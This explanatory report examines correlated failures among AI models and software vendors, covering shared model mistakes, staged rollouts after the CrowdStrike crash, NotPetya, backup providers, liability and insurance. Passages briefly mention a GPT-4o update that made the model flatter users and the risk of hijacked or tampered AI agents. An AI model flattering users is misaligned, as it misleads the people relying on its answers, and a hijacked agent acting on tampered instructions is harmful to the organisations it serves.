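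A model's name doesn't reliably show how much it differs from other models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could have found this out only by testing both.

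Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the others' answers. Each marker overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

Asking more models doesn't guarantee a better answer either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on questions where models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one. Part of the shortfall comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. Even so, if 15 models were each right only 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

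### Whether better models fail more alike

Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy is worrying because customers tend to choose the best models available. Older work on software offers a plausible explanation. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable while making the versions less diverse. Knight and Leveson had suggested that this could happen because testing may catch one programmer's unusual mistake more easily than a misunderstanding many programmers share. If AI models improve in a similar way, a growing proportion of their remaining mistakes will be ones they have in common.

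But Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from stronger models were less similar to other models' programs, both in how they were written and in which tests they failed. The difference may arise partly because a multiple-choice question can contain one tempting wrong answer that even good models choose, while a program can go wrong in many ways. Their overlap score may also explain part of it, because the score can't be very high when one program fails many more tests than the other, which is common when a strong model is compared with a weak one. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether models' failures become more alike as models improve.

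### Three forecasters or one?

The average of many people's guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses, so forecasting is a natural use for several models. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public prediction site. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the three models work almost as a single forecaster.

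The developers of these models have since released much stronger ones. The questions had been resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models' training data may also have included some of the answers. Spiro marked a question as probably leaked if all three models answered it correctly and with extreme confidence, and 27.1% of the questions met this test. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. This check would miss questions whose answers were in the training data of only one or two models.

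The larger problem is that Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. All three models are compared with the same outcome, so their errors move together even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people guess independently at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions whose answer is yes half the time. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro's figures alone therefore aren't enough to show that the models reason alike.

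*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) avoids this problem by recording only whether each forecast was right or wrong. It found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. The number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.68, this comes to about 1.4. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. The same formula gives about 1.2 for Spiro's three models, below the paper's figure of 1.3.

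### Similar models or hard questions?

Two students who never copied from each other can still miss the same exam questions because those questions were the hardest. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that earlier studies of AI models did not account enough for question difficulty. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. They treated each possible answer as a separate item, so the estimates could account for a wrong option that was especially easy to mistake for the right one. They then calculated how likely each model was to judge each option correctly, and looked for agreement between models beyond what ability and difficulty would produce.

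On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared. Some pairs of models that had looked strongly correlated agreed slightly less than expected.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method infers which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the method will classify the affected questions as hard and show no excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess agreement. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added other companies' models. The same thing happened with simple income-prediction programs that they had trained themselves and expected to be alike.

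Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which causes of agreement count as ordinary. Allowing for difficulty seems reasonable, but allowing for who built each AI model would remove much of what they are trying to find.

The Hugging Face data gave a clearer result than the Helm data. The Hugging Face models fell into two groups that differed more in who had built them than in which subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some real dependence remained. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or the sample was too uniform to reveal dependence.

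The 42% and 60% in Kim and colleagues' study are not enough evidence that AI companies' models have converged, because they compare the models with random guessing. Even people who think quite differently would agree more often than random guessers on a question with one tempting wrong answer.

### Why a backup still fails on hard cases

The dispute matters much less to an organisation that wants a second model to correct the first. In the example with hard inputs, the two versions fail independently on any given input, so they have no excess agreement once difficulty is taken into account, but they still both fail on 2.5% of all inputs. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, arguing that the reason versions fail together doesn't matter to the people who depend on the system.

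Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day with this pattern of difficulty, and its main model misreads 500. If the models failed independently, a second model with the same error rate would misread only 25 of those, but it would actually misread 250. Comparing the two models' answers would still be worthwhile, because it would reveal the other 250 mistakes and any claims the two misread in different ways.

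The cause does matter when the insurer tries to reduce the remaining mistakes. If both models fail because the scans are blurred, a third model will probably fail too, and the insurer needs better scans or a person who can phone the customer. If they fail because both learned from text that rarely mentions a certain kind of policy, a model trained on other data might succeed.

An insurer can estimate how often two models fail together by having staff check a few thousand claims that both have read. This becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion cases would take billions of cases.

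### When using the same model helps

Using one model can make errors easier to correct. If every hospital in a country uses the same model and one of them finds that it misreads a certain drug label, the provider can correct it for all of them. If the hospitals use ten different models with ten different faults, somebody has to find and fix each fault. Anthropic and OpenAI ended many of the faults described earlier with a single central change. But somebody has to notice the error, and a hospital that uses a different model may be the first to do so, because its results disagree with those of the other hospitals.

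Kim and colleagues found another possible benefit in a simulated job market. They had 20 models rate real résumés against real job descriptions, then matched 60 applicants with 30 employers that could each hire one person. When all the employers used the same model, the applicants who found jobs were more likely to be hired by the employers they preferred, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them.

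The shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to all 30 employers was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to only one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers ranked applicants at random. A shared model could therefore help people who don't have time to send dozens of applications.

Employers did worse under the shared model because they were less likely to hire the applicants people had rated highest. They did best when each used one of the latest models from five companies. Those models were more alike than randomly selected models, but they were more accurate, and in this case accuracy mattered more than diversity.

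In a simpler version of the simulation, every employer had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all of them used one model, they would all reject the same 75%. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interview anywhere. If the employers had each ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. The 20% may include people who were unsuitable for the job as well as people rejected because of mistakes the models shared.

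Applicants benefited because they were competing for a fixed number of jobs, so one person's rejection created an opening for another. Those benefits don't carry over to tasks such as reading invoices or X-rays. A patient whose tumour every model misses doesn't benefit from other patients being assessed the same way.

### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers could try to make models fail differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tested a training method that encourages several networks to represent their inputs in different ways. The method had worked in earlier experiments, but on language models, several variations of it failed to beat an ordinary group of networks that differed only by chance. Even these unplanned differences had some value, since the ordinary group performed better on unfamiliar text than one larger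 network.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) imagine several banks that train their models on the same data, and study mathematically how to make it unlikely that all the banks wrongly reject the same person.

A model can misjudge someone because of the data it learned from or because of random choices made during training, such as its starting values. If the random choices caused the mistake, training again with new ones may correct it. Cohen and colleagues show that this works well with "replicable" training methods. With such a method, two training runs that make the same random choices usually produce the same model, even from different samples of data, so most of a model's mistakes come from the random choices. As the banks train more models with new random choices, the chance that every model rejects the same qualified person falls exponentially,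 provided a single model is usually right about that person.

The proof covers programs that sort cases into two classes, and such programs are very different from large language models. But it gives developers a specific property to aim for, whereas the experiment with different representations relied on trial and error.

Repeated training cannot make up for missing data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual financial history, and the banks share 1,000 randomly chosen records. The chance that none of the records comes from that group is about 37%. Even models trained in very different ways may then all reject the group's members, because nothing in the data shows that these applicants repay their loans. The banks would need about 4,600 records to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%.

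## Staged updates and backups

Some faults will reach customers however carefully a vendor or AI provider tests. The vendor can limit how many customers receive a fault before somebody notices it, and customers can arrange a backup to use until it is fixed. Both precautions cost money and take time, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### How a staged rollout works

A vendor that stages its updates divides customers' computers into groups, often called rings. It sends each update to a small test group first, waits while it collects measurements, and compares them with those from before the update. If the measurements look normal, the vendor sends the update to a larger group and waits again. If they don't, it stops and restores the previous version.

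CrowdStrike now watches for crashes, sudden increases in false alarms, and slower performance. A vendor also has to notice computers that have stopped responding, because a computer that cannot start cannot report a crash.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file of July 2024 to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and had noticed the crashes before sending it to the rest, only 85,000 computers would have failed. At ten minutes per computer, repairing them by hand would have taken about 14,000 hours of work instead of 1.4 million.

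The result of a staged update depends on which computers are in the test group. Almost any Windows computer would have revealed the CrowdStrike fault, but McAfee's faulty update of 2010 mainly affected one version of Windows XP, so a test group without that version might have shown nothing. And 85,000 crashes could still be a disaster if many happened in emergency call centres. Vendors therefore often start with customers who have less to lose, such as those on Cloudflare's free plan.

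Staging also delays protection against new attacks. For example, a vendor might send an update to 1% of computers immediately, then expand it to 10% after four hours, 50% after eight and all of them after twelve. Computers would then get each update about nine and a half hours late on average. If an attack began just after the release, 99% of computers would not yet have the new protection.

Vendors are tempted to skip the wait between stages when an update is urgent. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 happened while the company was trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites, and attackers were looking for the same flaw. A shorter wait is a reasonable compromise for urgent updates, since a few minutes is enough to reveal a fault that crashes computers almost immediately.

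Frequent updates also overlap. Cloudflare started more than 50 rollouts of one system within seven days, often before the previous one had finished. If something goes wrong during such a week, engineers first have to work out which update caused it.

### Faults that a test group does not reveal

Some faults appear too rarely for a short trial to catch. If a change to an AI model spoils one answer in 10,000, the chance that at least one spoiled answer appears in 10,000 trials is

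1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = about 63%

Raising the chance of finding the fault to 95% takes about 30,000 trials. Reviewers must also recognise a bad answer when they see one. If they spot only one in ten bad answers, the chance of finding the fault in 10,000 trials falls to about 10%.

A large provider can easily run enough trials for a rare fault to appear. If it handles 100 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 will spoil about 100 answers a day. But if the model already gets 2% of answers wrong, those 100 will be hidden among about 20,000 ordinary mistakes. To find them, the provider would need to measure that particular kind of error, and it may not know which kind to look for.

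A longer trial doesn't help if the measurement is misleading. OpenAI's test users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so testing with more of them would only have made the company more confident. Questions with known answers are a more reliable test than users' approval, but they cover only the tasks the testers thought to include.

### What CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Cloudflare changed

CrowdStrike began staging its detection rules within weeks of the crash. Its *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. Customers can now set different schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or hold a computer on a fixed version of the rules. The sensor also detects when a computer keeps crashing and switches it to safe mode without waiting for a technician.

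Customers who use these controls to delay updates give up some protection, and they may lose some compensation if they wait too long to update the sensor itself. According to Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, CrowdStrike recommends staying within two versions of the latest sensor to be covered by its breach warranty, a promise to pay certain costs if intruders get in.

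Four months after the CrowdStrike crash, Microsoft launched a programme to make Windows more resilient, according to the reporter Eric Geller. Microsoft's *Windows security* sets out a rule requiring partner companies that make security products to release all their updates gradually and monitor the effects.

Moving security products out of the kernel has taken longer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected vendors a private preview of the necessary Windows functions in July 2025. Microsoft's *What's next* announced their general release for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. These functions let a security product outside the kernel monitor files, running programs and Windows settings, and block suspicious activity.

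Vendors still have to build products that use these functions. Sophos and Bitdefender planned to release their first such products by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to add support to Falcon in early 2027. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Alex Ionescu, said the functions would "augment" Falcon's kernel protection. The company argued in 2025 that it still needed kernel access because attackers operate there too. Falcon will therefore probably keep some code in the kernel, where a fault could still crash Windows.

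Microsoft has also built a remote repair system, described in *Quick machine recovery*. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it opens a small recovery system stored separately from ordinary Windows. The recovery system connects to the internet, looks for a repair on Microsoft's update service, installs it and restarts the computer. If Windows still won't start, the process repeats.

This could have saved technicians many trips in 2024, but it is off by default on centrally managed computers, the main kind affected by the CrowdStrike crash. It also needs Windows 11 and either a wired connection or Wi-Fi with an ordinary password, so it does not work on many office Wi-Fi networks, where each employee logs in separately. Microsoft calls it "best-effort" because it may not find a repair for every fault.

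Cloudflare finished its own overhaul in spring 2026. A new system called Snapstone sends out most internal settings changes gradually, monitors the network and automatically reverses any change that causes trouble. If the software that handles web traffic cannot read a new bot-detection file, it now keeps using the old one. If the old one is missing too, it lets visitors through without the check. These fallbacks would have kept customers' sites running in November 2025 even if the oversized file had reached every machine.

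Cloudflare also found that an outage could lock out its own engineers, because they used the company's products to reach their tools. It built backup ways to access 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised emergency procedures in April 2026.

Changes meant to make a system safer can also cause failures. Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February to a change that automated the removal of customers' internet addresses from one of its services. Engineers had made the change to replace a risky manual process, as part of the company's safety overhaul.

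| Change | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's staged detection rules | In use |
| Customers' control over those rules | Available, but customers must choose a schedule |
| Windows functions for security products outside the kernel | Released in November 2026, with Falcon support due in early 2027 |
| Microsoft's remote repair for PCs | Available, but off by default on centrally managed computers |
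| Microsoft's recovery tool for servers managed through its Azure Arc service | Preview, according to Microsoft's *Get your Arc-enabled Windows servers back online faster with Windows Recovery Environment* |
| Cloudflare's staged settings | In use for most internal changes |

The changes already in use mostly make a bad update less likely to reach everyone. Changes that would help after computers have crashed depend more on what each customer has installed and turned on.

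### Why staging would not have stopped NotPetya

Staged updates protect against a vendor's mistakes, but NotPetya's makers controlled the vendor's update server and could have skipped any stages. A test group would not have noticed the backdoor either. The first altered M.E.Doc update went out 74 days before the attack, and customers' accounting software kept working normally throughout.

Code signing, in which customers' computers reject any file without the vendor's digital signature, might have blocked that first altered update. If the vendor keeps its signing key on a machine that the update server cannot reach, an intruder who controls only the server cannot sign a malicious update. But ESET thought the attackers probably had M.E.Doc's source code, so they may have been able to insert the backdoor before the vendor signed the update. The SolarWinds intruders inserted their backdoor before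 signing, so the altered updates carried the company's genuine signature.

Signing updates would also not have stopped NotPetya once the backdoor was installed, because the backdoor itself ran the malware on 27 June and its makers had no reason to make it check for a signature.

Separated networks would have protected most of Maersk. A company can put its tax software on a computer that can reach the vendor and the tax office but not the rest of its network, and forbid administrators from logging in there with passwords that work elsewhere. NotPetya could then have destroyed the accounting records in Odessa without reaching Copenhagen. The drawback is that accountants have to move files between systems by an approved route, and administrators have more logins to manage.

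Offline copies don't prevent an attack, but they shorten the recovery. Maersk's surviving copy of Active Directory was offline only because of a power cut at the office that held it. A planned copy would be on a disconnected disk, along with the backup catalogue and restoration instructions. A company that makes a copy every week may lose up to a week of changes. It also has to check the copy before using it. For example, a copy made after 14 April 2017 could have contained the M.E.Doc backdoor.

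Microsoft's feature for restoring a PC to an earlier state keeps its snapshots on the same PC. The snapshots would help after a faulty update, but a program like NotPetya would probably destroy them along with everything else on the disk.

### Fixed versions and tests for AI models

Separation also limits the damage from a hijacked AI agent, which can change only the records it has permission to access. An organisation needs a fallback to keep working without the agent, and the right fallback depends on what has failed.

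| Precaution | Outage or withdrawal | Harmful change | Tampering | Mistakes shared by several models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | No | Yes, if the change is to the weights | Only if the version predates it | No | Missed improvements, and a forced move at retirement |
| Tests before switching | No | Yes, if the tests cover the fault | Rarely, because the trigger is unknown | Reveals some but does not correct them | Expert time and upkeep |
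| Second provider | Yes, unless both use the same failed layer | Yes, once noticed | Yes, once noticed | Partly | Extra reviews, monitoring and engineering |
| Open-weight model run locally | Yes | Yes, because the customer controls changes | Only if it happens after the download | Partly | Chips, staff and often a weaker model |
| Manual operation | Yes | Yes, once noticed | Yes, once noticed | Mostly | Staff, training and slower work |

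Customers can postpone a change of model by staying on a fixed version, but only until the provider retires it, usually on a date announced in advance. After that, requests for the old version fail or go to a newer one. Customers who have put off the move must all make it before the same date, so a flaw in the replacement may reach many of them within a few weeks. Those who start testing the replacement as soon as it appears have longer to find problems and can keep using the old version while the provider fixes them.

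The most useful tests are real cases from the customer's own work, with answers that staff have checked. An insurer testing 1,000 such claims would almost certainly notice if misreadings rose from 2% to 5%, but a fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing. Running the same cases every week can also catch changes the provider makes to filters or serving software without changing the model version.

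Hudson (2026), who works at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, explains in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* why even a large bank struggles to do this for every model. The bank has to complete security checks and supplier agreements before it can start testing a new model. Experts must also write questions that distinguish one strong model from another, then revise them when products or regulations change.

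Hudson's alternative combines the published results of 452 tests to compare 288 models on different kinds of banking work. This could help a bank choose two or three candidates cheaply. But public scores cannot show whether a model misreads that bank's own forms, and Hudson presents the method as a preliminary screen that does not replace internal tests.

### How Slack added a second cloud

The workplace messaging company Slack has published an unusually detailed account of how it set up backups for its AI models. In 2023 it ran models on computers it reserved from Amazon. In mid-2024 it moved to Bedrock, an Amazon service that runs models from many developers for customers. For each AI feature, such as summarising a conversation, Slack chose backup models that could take over automatically.

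This protected Slack if one model slowed down or failed, but an outage across Amazon's service could still stop all the models Slack used. By early 2026 Slack had added Google's cloud, which also gave it access to models that Amazon did not offer.

Slack's software continually measures how quickly each model starts to answer and how many requests fail. If either measure passes a set limit, a mechanism called a circuit breaker sends the model's requests elsewhere. The software then tries the model with a few requests and gradually sends more as the model recovers. This works like a staged rollout and avoids overwhelming a service that has just restarted.

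Slack also sends a small share of real requests to a new model before adopting it. When it moved to Bedrock, it compared the old and new services side by side and kept the ability to switch back immediately. It reports that customers experienced no incidents during the move.

The second cloud created a lot of extra work for Slack. Amazon and Google report errors differently, so Slack had to write software to translate the errors into a common form. It built its own monitoring because neither company's tools covered both clouds, and its engineers had to learn to repair both. Security, legal and compliance staff also reviewed the new arrangement. A small company may not have enough people to do all this.

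Slack says matching models to tasks improved quality by about 10% on complex reasoning and cut waiting times by about 67% on some short, fast tasks. These gains may justify much of the expense even if Amazon never has another major outage. However, the figures are Slack's own, and its account includes no example of Google taking over during a failure of Amazon's whole service.

Running the same Claude version on both Amazon and Google protects a company against a fault in either cloud, but not against a model withdrawal like that of Fable 5. A working backup for an AI feature is also of little use if the application around it is down. Amazon's failure in October 2025, for example, disrupted Slack itself.

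Slack treats worsening customer feedback as a reason to switch models, which could catch some silent declines in quality. This would have been less useful against a change like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Local models and manual work

An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids a provider's outages, withdrawals and unannounced changes, but it needs suitable chips, people to maintain them and a plan for busy periods.

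Slack's experience with reserved computers shows why that is expensive. Suitable chips were often unavailable, and new capacity took too long to start when demand rose suddenly. For some features, peak demand was ten times as high as demand in quiet periods. If the peak lasts eight hours a day, computers that can handle it will run at an average of only 40% of their capacity over the full day.

A company can spend less on a backup by choosing a smaller model and using it only for the most important work. During an outage, a hospital might use one to turn doctors' dictation into notes and let less urgent tasks wait. Staff should compare the backup's answers with the main model's in advance to find problems, such as a common form it cannot read.

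Manual work is the most independent fallback and the hardest to keep ready. An insurer that receives 10,000 claims a day would need 100 trained people if each can read 100 a day. If it has kept only ten, they can handle the 1,000 most urgent claims each day, and the backlog will grow by 9,000 a day. That backlog may be acceptable for an afternoon but not for a 19-day withdrawal.

Staff also lose skills they don't use. A drill in which they handle a morning's claims without AI keeps them in practice, and shows which instructions, passwords or records they could not reach if the system failed. It may also reveal a fault in the model that no one has noticed, because staff will be reading claims the model would normally handle alone.

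### When everyone needs the same backup

A fallback that works for one company may fail when thousands of companies need it at once. Suppose a provider handles 40% of all demand and suddenly stops. The other providers were handling the remaining 60%, so to take on the extra work they would need to increase their output by

40 / 60 = about 67%

For a provider with 10% of demand, the others would need only about 11% more. For one with 60%, they would need 150% more.

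Providers are unlikely to keep that much capacity idle. If the remaining companies normally use 80% of their capacity, they can absorb only 15 of the missing 40 percentage points. A quarter of all demand would go unserved, or requests would slow down for everyone, including customers whose own provider had not failed. The calculation also optimistically assumes that any spare chip can run any customer's work.

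*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that puts the three largest providers of general-purpose models at more than 80% of deployments. If those three shared 80% of demand equally and one failed, the remaining providers would together have to handle about 36% more demand. The increase would be greater if the largest provider failed, since it probably has more than an equal share. Two of the three might also fail together if they rent space in the same data centre.

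A company can reserve backup capacity, but it pays for computers it rarely uses. Amazon's reserved service often required Slack to commit for one to six months. Slack later moved much of its work to shared capacity, which customers pay for as they use it. This was cheaper and more flexible, but it depended on Amazon having enough for everyone. Slack kept reserved capacity for busy features that need quick answers and used the shared pool for work such as nightly summaries.

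Separating urgent work from work that can wait would also help in a general shortage of capacity. If each company postponed its nightly reports, providers could serve more of the urgent requests. But a company gains little if it is the only one to postpone work, and software that switches providers automatically can move a great deal of work within seconds, before anyone has decided what is urgent.

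The gateway, the software that switches a customer between providers, can fail too. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time, independently. A customer with only one loses service for about 88 hours a year, while a customer who can switch is without both for less than an hour. A gateway that is down 0.1% of the time adds almost nine hours of downtime. The customer is still much better off than with one provider, but most of the remaining downtime comes from the gateway.

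Slack built its own routing software, so a bug in it affects only Slack. When many companies use the same gateway, its failure can cut all of them off from every provider at once. A compromised gateway can also expose their keys to several providers, as the LiteLLM attack showed. A company can limit both risks by keeping a direct connection to one provider for urgent work, using a separate key that it never stores in the gateway.

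## Regulation, liability and insurance

A company that pays for a second AI provider also helps others, because it can keep serving people when its competitors cannot, but it bears the whole cost. Suppose a backup costs a hospital group $1 million a year. On average, it saves the group $800,000 a year in lost work and saves neighbouring hospitals another $500,000, because they can send patients to the group when a model they all use fails. The backup saves $1.3 million in total, which is more than it costs, but the group would lose $200,000 a year by buying it.

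Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of AI agents. In the model, when failures can spread between organisations, each organisation invests too little in prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far a failure can spread. They see this as a reason for regulators to act.

Vendors face the same problem. Suppose extra testing costs a vendor $10 million a year and reduces its customers' expected losses by $50 million. If its contracts make it liable for only $2 million of those losses, the vendor saves money by skipping the tests, unless it expects a failure to drive customers away.

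The 2024 crash did little lasting damage to CrowdStrike's business. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the company kept beating financial expectations afterwards, and the company raised its full-year forecast when it reported results for the quarter to July 2026 (CrowdStrike, 2026). The fear of losing customers still had some effect, since the company began releasing its detection rules in stages within weeks, long before any court had ruled against it.

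### Why vendors owe so little

*The CrowdStrike Outage and the Importance of Requiring Limitation of Liability* quotes CrowdStrike's standard contract, which caps most claims at the fees for the product over the customer's subscription term. AI providers use similar clauses. According to ConductAtlas, a website that compiles companies' terms, Anthropic's commercial terms generally exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, and they cap other claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

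An insurer that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million because the model misreads claims could therefore recover at most 4% of its loss. If it had to rent another provider's model at short notice, it would also have to pay for that.

Vendors have good reasons for these caps. Parametrix estimated the losses from the CrowdStrike crash at $5.4 billion, which exceeds CrowdStrike's revenue of about $4 billion for that financial year. If CrowdStrike had owed the full amount, it might have gone bankrupt, leaving its customers with only part of their money and without their security vendor. Customers who expected full compensation would also have less reason to prepare for a failure.

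But contracts can also make a shared weakness harder to find. CrowdStrike's standard terms forbid customers from stress-testing its products or publishing data on their performance, though customers may compare products for their own use.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is trying to recover more than such a cap would allow. The Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer said CrowdStrike should owe less than $10 million, under 2% of the loss Delta claimed.

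Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. According to ASIS International, the airline wants compensation, legal costs and punitive damages. CrowdStrike filed its own suit in federal court, asking for a ruling that the contract limited what it owed.

Delta's most important claim is gross negligence, which means carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake. Lawyers told TechTarget that proving it would override the liability cap. Delta argues that CrowdStrike sent out the update with hardly any testing and without a staged rollout.

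Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of computer trespass, because Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates. CrowdStrike's version settings did not cover the faulty file, so the claim may depend on whether refusing one kind of update also means refusing another that the vendor treats separately. AI customers who choose a model version fixed to a particular date could face the same question if the provider changes a filter.

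On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let both claims go ahead. CRN reports that she cited a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". She rejected Delta's fraud claim over statements made before the two companies signed their contract in June 2022. She was also unpersuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond those the contract allowed.

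Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that the ruling let Delta pursue much of its case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the accusations would justify a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) listed the case as still in discovery, the stage at which each side hands over evidence.

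Other people who sued over the crash have had less success against CrowdStrike.

| Who sued | Whom they sued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | CrowdStrike | Dismissed in June 2025, and an appeals court agreed in May 2026 |
| Airline passengers | Delta | Some claims could proceed, after a ruling in January 2026 |
| Investors | CrowdStrike and some of its officers | Dismissed in January 2026, with no appeal |
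| Shareholders suing on the company's behalf | CrowdStrike's officers and directors | Courts dismissed the remaining cases in March and April 2026 |

The passengers lost their case against CrowdStrike because a federal law bars state-law claims about airline services. CrowdStrike (2025) quotes the court as saying that the law applies even when passengers sue a software vendor instead of an airline. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that passengers could revive some of their claims against Delta. Delta may therefore have to compensate passengers for an outage that began at CrowdStrike, and may recover little of that money from CrowdStrike.

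CrowdStrike spent about $178 million on the incident in the two financial years to January 2026, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*, and another $18 million in the following quarter. Both amounts are net of expected insurance payments and exclude the packages it offered to keep customers. The two amounts total less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate of the losses. The company also offered settlements to some customers, but these were too small to matter to its accounts, and its insurers are covering all of them.

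A win for Delta would help customers who can prove that a vendor was extremely careless, but it would do much less for those harmed by an ordinary mistake, such as a small error in an AI model that passed reasonable tests.

### Why correlated claims defeat insurance

A customer that cannot recover its losses from the vendor may turn to its own insurer. Insurance works well when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and claims should exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If investors want an 8% return on $20 million held in reserve, the insurer needs to charge each company about $12,000 a year before its other costs.

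Now suppose all 1,000 companies lose $1 million when one AI provider fails, which happens once in 100 years. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once. At the same 8%, holding that much in reserve costs $80 million a year, so each company would have to pay about $90,000 a year. Most would probably refuse, even though each faces the same risk as before.

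Insurers usually spread large risks by buying cover from reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. A reinsurer can cover earthquakes in Japan and hurricanes in Florida because both are unlikely to happen in the same year. Covering AI users in both places spreads the risk much less if they use the same model, because one failure could affect both groups at once. The reinsurer can still hold a modest amount of AI risk alongside unrelated risks such as hurricanes, so insurers can cover losses from a shared failure up to a limit.

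### The dispute over war exclusions

NotPetya led to large claims under policies that insurers had not designed for such an attack. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, which covered damage to computers and data. Its insurers refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023, when about $700 million was still in dispute. The appeals court held that the war exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and that harm to a company's computers through accounting software did not qualify, whoever was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court decided the case.

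The food company Mondelez had sued Zurich, its insurer, for more than $100 million in 2018. Its policy expressly covered damage from malicious code, but Zurich denied the claim under a similar war exclusion. They settled in October 2022, during the trial. Neither company disclosed the terms, so the settlements left other policyholders with little guidance.

From March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. Policies also had to set out how the insurer and policyholder would decide whether a state was responsible, and specify whether computers outside the affected country remained covered.

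An attack like NotPetya would therefore lead to different arguments today. If it crippled Ukraine, one policy might still cover Merck's computers in the United States, while another might not. If an attacker tampered with an AI model used in many countries, insurers and customers might have to argue over which country the attack had crippled.

### Who paid for the CrowdStrike losses

The CrowdStrike crash had no attacker, so war exclusions did not apply. Even so, Parametrix estimated that cyber insurance would cover only about $540 million to $1.1 billion of the Fortune 500 companies' losses, or 10% to 20%. Many large companies had to bear the first part of any loss themselves, and their policies' upper limits were low compared with the cost of a long outage.

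Cyber policies also commonly pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours. Many airlines' problems lasted longer than that, but the AI outages of 3 September 2026 were shorter, so a customer with such a policy would have borne the loss itself. Many policies exclude losses from government orders, which could leave customers without cover for a withdrawal like that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

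Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers paid United, and that the airline is suing the eighth for its $5 million share. The eighth insurer argues that other parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The seven payments suggest that most of United's insurers accepted a faulty update as a valid reason to claim.

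### How insurers treat shared AI models

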